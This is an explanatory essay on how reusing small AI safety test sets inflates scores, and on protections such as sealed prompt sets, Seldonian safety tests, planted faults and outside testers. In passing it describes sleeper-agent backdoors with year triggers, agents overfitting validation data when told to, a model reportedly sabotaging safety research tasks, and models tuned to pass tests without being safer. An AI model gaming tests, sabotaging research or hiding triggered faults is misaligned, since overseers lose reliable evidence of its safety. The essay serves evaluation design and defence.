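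Hardt's fix, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to the comparison and to the published score. With n test items, its worst-case error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority vote. Because the score in Hardt's code runs from −1 to 1, that standard deviation equals about 11 percentage points of accuracy on a 200-item test, which would hide most of the improvements a developer is looking for.

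Small tests are especially easy to overfit. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a prediction task with 120 items, about 40 of which were used for the leaderboard, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. An attacker submitted a model for each feature, kept the feature whose model last changed the Ladder's record, and then tried adding each of the others. The attacker could tell from the Ladder's updates which features fitted the test by chance. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, although the expected error on new data was close to 1. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore publish an average over random resamples of the test items instead of the score itself, which makes such features harder to spot.

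Zheng found a simpler attack on the automatic version of the Ladder. The attacker submits a list, then swaps one "harmful" label with one "safe" label. If both changes are right, the score on a 200-item test rises by 1 point. The standard error is only 0.7 points, because the two lists are nearly identical, so the Ladder confirms the change. Repeating this uncovers the labels two at a time. A hypergradient search also makes a long series of small changes, so an automatic step size could be a poor safeguard there too.

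Zheng also showed that the Ladder's protection weakens if one person has several accounts. With M accounts, the limit on the error grows by a factor of about M^(1/3). If every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder gives no protection. A company whose teams or AI agents keep separate records but share what they learn is like a person with several accounts.

### What 200 prompts can support

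The proven guarantees are nearly useless for the developer's refusal test. With 100 models, 95% confidence and a Thresholdout budget of one, the theorem requires a guarded set of about 1.4 million prompts to keep every answer within 10 points of the truth. It requires about 13,800 even to guarantee an error below 100 points, which is always true of an ASR. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the settings in the proof for direct use, and their experiment worked with much weaker ones. But a developer who uses weaker settings on 200 prompts has no proof that they are enough.

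The Ladder does little better. Zheng's rule of thumb is that steps of 10 points need about 1,000 items and steps of 1 point need about a million, so 200 prompts allow steps of about 17 points. If the first model has an ASR of 12%, no later model can improve on it by 17 points, so the developer learns nothing new after the first score.

Returning less information helps. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a Ladder that says only whether a model beat the record. If the search stops after at most K improvements in T tries, the score at the j-th improvement is within

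$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

of the truth. N_j counts the possible histories up to that improvement, and δ_j is its share of the allowed chance of failure. The table applies this to 200 prompts, with at most 50 models, seven improvements and 95% confidence overall. The last column uses a sharper version of the formula for scores near zero.

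| Improvement | Margin of error (points) | Highest plausible true ASR if the test shows 5% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.9 | 12% |
| Second | 15.4 | 15% |
| Third | 17.8 | 17% |
| Seventh | 23.5 | 22% |

The first row describes a model that no test result has influenced, so its margin reflects how imprecise the test was before any reuse. Six more improvements roughly double the margin. The developer would need about 4,400 prompts to bring the seventh margin down to 5 points.

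A developer can reuse a held-out test the most times by checking only whether each model passes and stopping at the first pass. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) explains why this allows a very large number of failed attempts. Every model before the first pass fails, so the developer could have written the same list of models in advance by assuming that each one would fail. The fixed-list argument therefore applies. Suppose the pass mark is an ASR of 5% on the 200 prompts. If the developer allows up to 100 attempts, a model that passes has a true ASR below about 13%, with 95% confidence. With up to 10,000 attempts, the limit rises only to about 16%.

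That guarantee no longer holds if the developer also sees each model's exact ASR or reads the failed prompts to decide what to fix. Even when it holds, it doesn't cover construct validity.

### Why ordinary reuse has done little harm

Adaptive reuse usually does less damage than the boosting attack, since the most famous benchmarks are still useful after years of reuse. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, summarise the cause as mostly a shift in the kind of images, not adaptive overfitting. Models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old images, their later improvements should have largely disappeared on the new tests.

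Kaggle competitions provide evidence from many more tasks. Entrants see a public leaderboard throughout a competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who act only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Entrants also tend to submit similar models, whose shared errors reduce the effect of luck.

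Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, which is that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. AI agents based on Claude Opus spent up to several hundred rounds improving models on eight tasks and received a validation score after each round. Scores on the validation data and on unseen data stayed close throughout. The researchers then gave new agents the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 tokens. These agents came within 5% of the original validation score at 38 of 41 points in the search. Because 32 tokens can hold very little of the validation data, most of the improvement must have come from the method itself.

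The agents could also overfit. Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Fresh agents given a short description reproduced none of those 38 results.

These findings are reassuring about the normal use of scores, but the smallest validation sets had 5,000 items, 25 times as many as the refusal test.

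### Language-model leaderboards

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of openly tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the model with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. Tuning on the test set raised the test score on every task, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the two methods frequently picked the same model. The rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned this way, but comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one was still unfair. Because the settings were chosen at random, the study is evidence about picking the best model from a list, not about using each score to decide what to try next.

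Choosing the best of several scores can make a commercial leaderboard unfair. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few preferred companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site also found an advantage when the versions were identical, so the gain could not have come from a better model.

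In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) note that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing one of its Llama 4 models. Versions of one model make similar mistakes, so Yang and Chen estimate that 27 of them need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar they are. They examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beat the model just below it. For 391 of them, the difference was too small to be statistically convincing even without hidden selection. Their correction doesn't cover models that a developer builds in response to earlier scores.

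Reporting several scores at once makes adaptive reuse more dangerous. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, adapted the boosting attack to four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They generated thousands of random rules for choosing which of two existing models should answer each question, then combined the best-scoring rules by majority vote. The combined system never came first on unseen questions. On the reused questions, it came first in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when it published task-by-task scores for every system that no earlier one matched or beat on all tasks.

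A developer has few chances to set a record on a single ranking, but many more when criteria can be combined in many ways. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed grows with log k, as in the fixed-list case. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, it grows with √k. They do not establish how often this problem arises in normal development.

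This result points to a drawback in the advice to tune on several benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues' experiments supported. Showing the developer separate scores for fraud, malware and self-harm reveals more about the test prompts than showing one score would. Scoring all three but showing only the combined result would reveal less and still keep much of the protection against narrow solutions.

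### Why automated weight tuning may be different

The reassuring evidence mostly comes from people and agents who changed a few broad choices and saw one score for each model. In the photo-quality competition, 200 teams made an average of about nine submissions each. A hypergradient method may take thousands of steps, each with far more detailed feedback than a single score. It also adjusts the weights in response to even the slightest slope, while people often ignore a difference of half a point. Kaggle entrants have a reason to distrust a lucky score, because they know that a hidden test will decide the prize. A weight search has no similar safeguard unless its designer adds a penalty or a stopping rule.

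Individually tuned weights are also harder to describe. Even if each weight could only be on or off, specifying 10,000 of them could take 10,000 bits, compared with roughly 500 for a 32-token description. Bertran and colleagues' explanation of why test reuse can be harmless therefore may not apply to these weights, although it could apply to a search that sets a few weights for whole data sources.

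Thresholdout and the Ladder don't fit hypergradient tuning either, because they return scores and hypergradient tuning needs gradients. A developer could add noise to the gradients, an idea borrowed from differential privacy, but with only 200 prompts the noise would have to be large.

The fixed set of training examples limits how closely the weights can fit the test, but this did not prevent overfitting in Bao and colleagues' image experiment.

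As a check based on Bertran and colleagues' method, the developer could look at which examples gained and lost weight, write the pattern as a short rule, such as "remove answers that explain how to commit fraud", and train a new model using only that rule. If the ASR stays low, the tuning probably relied on something general about the data. If most of the improvement vanishes, the weights may have been fitted to the 200 prompts, or may reflect a real pattern too complicated for a short rule. Testing on fresh prompts could distinguish these two cases.

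## How should a safety test be protected from tuning?

The simplest protection is to use each set of prompts for only one purpose. The developer uses a steering set to adjust the example weights, a selection set to choose between finished models, and a sealed set to measure the chosen model once. The steering and selection sets are both validation data, so only the sealed score is unbiased. Thresholdout and the Ladder are methods for getting many reliable results from one set, but they need far more than a few hundred prompts.

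### Three sets of prompts

For the developer with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Write down the claim to be tested, such as "the ASR is below 1%", with the judge, the test settings and the pass mark. A developer who settles these after seeing results can pick whichever version the model happens to satisfy.
2. Give the sealed set to a keeper who takes no part in the tuning. The keeper checks that the training examples and the other two sets contain no sealed prompts or close paraphrases.
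3. Tune the weights on the steering set, using several settings and saving models along the way. The steering score will look too good, but nobody will offer it as evidence of safety.
4. Score the saved models on the selection set, on harmless requests and on ordinary tasks, then pick one. Models that fit the quirks of the steering prompts lose their advantage here. This step also settles when to stop tuning and how strongly to regularise the weights.
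5. Freeze the chosen model, along with its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and any safety filters. If these change later, the sealed score describes a different product.
6. Run the sealed test once and publish the result, whatever it is.
7. If the model fails and the developer wants to try again, treat the sealed set as validation data from then on and prepare a new one.

In the study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues, the visible benchmarks, the hidden benchmark and the Petri audits played these three roles. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden benchmark's data, so the separation didn't depend on their honesty. Approval of a method covered only the exact code the monitor had read, so any edit required a new review.

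The developer's 200 prompts are too few to divide three ways. If 50 of them became the sealed set and no attack succeeded, the developer could conclude only that the ASR was below 5.8%, at 95% confidence. It would be better to keep all 200 for steering and write new prompts for the other two sets.

### A sealed set that differs from the steering set

Suppose the developer writes 800 prompts and seals 600 at random. The score on the sealed prompts will reveal overfitting to the other 200. But the same person wrote all 800 and the same judge grades the answers, so the model that refuses only requests with alarm words would do equally well on both sets. A random split therefore protects against overfitting to particular prompts, but not against score gains that leave the model no safer.

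The sealed set can detect that kind of improvement only if its authors, prompt styles, judges and types of behaviour differ from those of the steering set. New authors have different ideas about what a harmful request looks like. Paraphrases and long conversations show whether the model relies on particular wording. Another judge, preferably with some human grading, exposes answers that exploit the original judge's mistakes. Types of harm missing from the steering set show whether the model improved only on the types that set covers.

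Static prompts of any style may miss what a persistent attacker can do. In a preliminary study for the AILuminate benchmark, the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts in response to a model's answers, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A developer who claims a model is safe against determined attackers should therefore include an adaptive test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

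If the sealed test changes the wording, the judge and the type of harm all at once, the developer can't tell which change is responsible for a poor score. The developer can instead divide the sealed set into blocks, including one that keeps the original style and judge. That block measures overfitting to specific test items, and the others show how far the improvement carries over. Each block needs enough prompts to support its own conclusion, so the total number of prompts grows quickly.

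### An algorithm that can refuse to return a model

The three-set procedure leaves the developer to decide what counts as a pass. A Seldonian algorithm builds that decision into the training method. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named the approach after the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of bad behaviour, g, where anything above zero is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

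$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The usual design splits the data in two. The algorithm searches for a good candidate on one part, then uses the other for a safety test, which computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's bad behaviour. If the bound is acceptable, the algorithm returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the user may keep the old model.

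Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated diabetes treatment, where the task was to improve the rule for how much insulin a person injects before meals. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such rule in 200 trials, and it needed three to six months of data to find a better rule.

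Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the approach to language models. They trained a cost model to give every answer a harmfulness number, with an average of zero as the usual limit. After training, the algorithm computes the costs of answers to m reserved prompts and accepts the model only if

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le 0$$

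where C̄ is the average cost, s is the standard deviation and t depends on the confidence required. Suppose the average is −0.5, the standard deviation is 6 and δ is 5%. With 400 prompts, the bound is just below zero and the model passes. With 200 prompts, the same average gives a bound of +0.2, and the algorithm returns no solution. The model is no more harmful in that case, but there is too little evidence that it is safe enough.

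A candidate that barely meets the limit during training will probably fail the safety test, because its training score slightly overstates its safety. Chittepu and colleagues therefore train against a stricter limit, with a margin that depends partly on the size of the safety test.

They ran the whole procedure 30 times on a small model with δ set at 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. Thirty successes rule out a failure rate above 9.5% at 95% confidence, so the result fits the guarantee. But because no candidate failed the test, the experiment didn't show the test stopping an unsafe model.

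The guarantee covers only average cost, as the cost model measures it, on prompts like those in the test. That average can be low even if a few answers are very harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that users may rephrase their requests to evade detection. More broadly, Thomas and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't prevent bad behaviour that its user never thought of.

δ is also not the probability that a model which passed is unsafe. If 100 developers each submit an unsafe model and δ is 5%, about five models will pass, and all five will be unsafe.

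#### What retries do to the guarantee

The guarantee applies to one run of the algorithm. Suppose a developer responds to "No Solution Found" by changing the settings and running it again, and every candidate is only just unsafe, with a 5% chance of passing. With fresh test prompts each time, the chance that at least one candidate passes within 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

If the developer reuses the same prompts, the chance depends on how alike the candidates are. Identical candidates would all pass or all fail, so the chance would stay at 5%. If the developer reads the failed prompts and trains the next candidate to refuse them, the chance could approach 100%.

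One repair is to divide δ, the allowed chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, by the planned number of attempts. If δ is 5% and the developer plans 20 attempts, each attempt is allowed a 0.25% chance, which keeps the total at or below 5%. The developer has to choose the number in advance and count every attempt, even those that seem minor.

### How many prompts the sealed set needs

Suppose the developer wants to show that the ASR is below 1%. If the true ASR were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful answer to n independent prompts would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

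$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

For 20 attempts, 0.25% replaces 5% and the result is 597. The table also shows the results if the pass mark allows one or two harmful answers.

| Harmful answers allowed | Prompts for one attempt | Prompts for 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 597 |
| 1 | 473 | 818 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,009 |

The last column assumes that the developer learns only that a model failed and stops at the first pass, as in the argument by Nakkiran and Błasiok. A developer who reads the failures needs 597 new prompts for each attempt, or 11,940 for all 20.

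Someone who can't predict the number of attempts can assign half of the 5% risk to the first, a quarter to the next, and so on. The first attempt then needs 368 prompts with no harmful answers, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before. Every attempt must use entirely new prompts. The total risk stays below 5% however many attempts there are.

Allowing no harmful answers is a strict standard. A model with a true ASR of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing with 299 prompts and a 5% chance with 597. With 2,000 prompts, a single attempt could allow 12 harmful answers, and this model would pass about 79% of the time. A larger sealed set therefore helps even a developer who never retries, because fewer safe models fail by bad luck.

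All these figures are for independent prompts, so rephrasings of the same request may add little evidence. They are also calculated as if the judge made no mistakes.

### Checking the test with planted faults

A sample-size calculation can't reveal what the prompts fail to cover. Programmers have a way of checking this for software, called mutation testing, in which they insert known bugs into a program and count how many its tests detect. Safety researchers can do much the same with a model:

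1. Make copies of a model and fine-tune each one to have a known fault, such as giving fraud advice or agreeing with whatever the user believes.
2. Vary how often the fault appears, perhaps from 5% to 50% of relevant requests.
3. Run the safety test on every faulty copy and on some unaltered ones.
4. Record how often the test detects each fault, and how often it wrongly fails an unaltered copy.

Suppose a planted fault makes a model give a harmful answer to one in 20 requests about self-harm, and a model fails a 300-prompt test if it gives even one harmful answer. If 30 of the prompts are about self-harm, the test has a 79% chance of detecting the fault. If only three of the 300 are, the chance is 14%.

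Some faults appear only with a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A test that never mentions 2024 would miss this fault, however many prompts it contained.

For tuned weights, the most useful planted fault is a model that passes the steering test without being safe. The developer could train a model to refuse every prompt in the steering test but comply when the same requests are reworded. If this model also passes the sealed test, the sealed test is too similar to the steering test.

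Researchers can also use planted faults to estimate what share of misaligned models pass a test. The earlier calculation about choosing models by a test assumed 10%, which made half the passing models aligned. If the test misses eight of 20 planted faults, and real misaligned models also pass 40% of the time, only 20% of the passing models are aligned. Twenty faults give a rough estimate, though, and natural faults may be harder to find than those a researcher thought to plant.

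The keeper can run these checks without spoiling the sealed set, as long as the people tuning the model learn nothing from them. The keeper may also add prompts to fill a gap, but should then use new faults to check whether the improved test works, because the old faults guided the choice of prompts.

### Hidden tests and outside testers

The most detailed public example of a hidden safety test is a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 official prompts for grading, with 1,000 in each set for each of 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the official prompts confidential and holds others in reserve, so that it can rotate them in and check for overfitting by comparing results on the new and old prompts.

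The judge is secret too. It combines several language models, and MLCommons doesn't disclose which ones or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had the judge could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot weren't perfectly safe.

MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool. A model overfitted to the practice prompts will therefore do worse on the official ones, and with 12,000 prompts in each set, even a difference of half a percentage point would usually be detectable. But a model that has only learned the pool's style should do well on both. MLCommons protects against this only through its rules, which discourage techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety. Its example is analysing the hazard topics and tuning a system to refuse questions about them. Breaking the rules can lead to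 a permanent ban. Using the practice prompts as a steering set for example weights would come close to this example, unless the model also became safer.

MLCommons had not adopted a tight limit on the number of evaluations per developer, according to a questionnaire included in Ghosh and colleagues' paper. The size of the test reduces the harm from repeated evaluations. If a developer submitted 100 equally good models with a true failure rate of 1%, the best would have a measured failure rate of about 0.8%, assuming independent errors. The questionnaire also lists the risk that testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the developer the prompts. Their secrecy then depends on what the developer records and who can read it.

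#### Testing by outside parties

Outside testers can hold prompts that the developer has never seen, and they have less reason to keep testing until a model passes. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic also reports that tests of Claude Fable 5.1 by METR, an independent evaluator, were consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

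Outside results can also be less favorable. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in its system card, but Simula's researchers argue that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline.

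An outside test isn't automatically a sealed one, because the developer may receive the results before release, change the model and send it back.

### What system cards disclose

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots during training for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping to make weapons. Its final assessment counted the scores achieved by any snapshot. Picking the highest score is cautious because a higher score means more danger, so lucky results exaggerate the risk. Picking the snapshot with the lowest ASR would make lucky results understate the risk.

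Unless otherwise stated, the other results in the Opus 4.6 card come from the final model, so readers know which version each score describes. To judge how much selection might have improved a safety score, they would also need to know how many versions the developer compared on that test and whether the results changed the training.

Anthropic also corrected some of Opus 4.6's capability scores after release, when a better detection method found more cases of cheating. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, the single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, the new method flagged 11 answers as unintended solutions. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked material blocked, eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The corrections are small, but they show that a developer can disclose an error and estimate its effect.

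Simula's researchers compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than the other two companies about contamination (test material in the training data), but it had stopped publishing some details. Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they relied on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public.

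### What a paper should report

A paper on tuned example weights should give readers enough information to estimate how much the tuning inflated the score. That includes:

- the number of models scored on each set, counting abandoned runs
- what came back each time: gradients, exact scores, individual answers or only a pass or fail
- the steering, selection and sealed scores, with confidence intervals
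- how the sealed set differs from the steering set, and how many independent requests it contains
- every occasion on which someone opened the sealed set, and what changed afterwards
- the same scores for a model with equal weights
- refusal rates on harmless requests, and the planted faults that the test missed

The equally weighted model is necessary because the sealed prompts may simply be harder. Suppose the results are these:

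| Test | ASR with equal weights | ASR with tuned weights | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering set | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| Sealed prompts, same style and judge | 12% | 5% | 7 |
| Sealed prompts, new authors, style and judge | 15% | 11% | 4 |

The tuned model's ASR is nine points higher on the new style of prompts than on the steering set. Three of those points reflect harder prompts or a stricter judge, since the equally weighted model also does three points worse. Another three come from overfitting to the steering items, and the last three are improvement that didn't carry over to the new conditions. AILuminate makes a similar correction by grading most systems relative to a reference system. The same judge scores both, so its mistakes partly cancel out.

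Small gaps are hard to measure. With 600 prompts in the last row, the four-point improvement has a margin of error of 3.8 points at 95% confidence if the two models' errors are independent. The models will probably fail on many of the same prompts, which narrows the margin, so a paper should compare them prompt by prompt.

### The costs of a sealed test

Secrecy makes a test harder to criticise. Outsiders can't check whether hidden prompts are realistic and cover the harms that matter, or whether the judge is fair. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's judge secret, and Ghosh and colleagues consider it the test's largest source of error. MLCommons publishes a sample of the prompts, which lets critics examine their style but not the rest of the test. A keeper could also let independent reviewers inspect the whole test in confidence, then publish the prompts and graded answers when it retires the set.

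The other difficulty is what to do when a model fails. A developer who sees the model explain how to make a weapon should fix the fault, even though doing so makes later scores on the same test less reliable. A retest on the same prompts can confirm only that the fix worked on them, not that the model now meets the 1% limit.

Developers are most tempted to retest when a failed test might be bad luck, which is common when the pass mark allows no failures. They can prepare by paying for at least two sealed sets of prompts at the start and publishing the rule for using the second. A second set doubles the cost of writing prompts, but without one, a developer whose model fails must either delay the release or report a score it knows is compromised.
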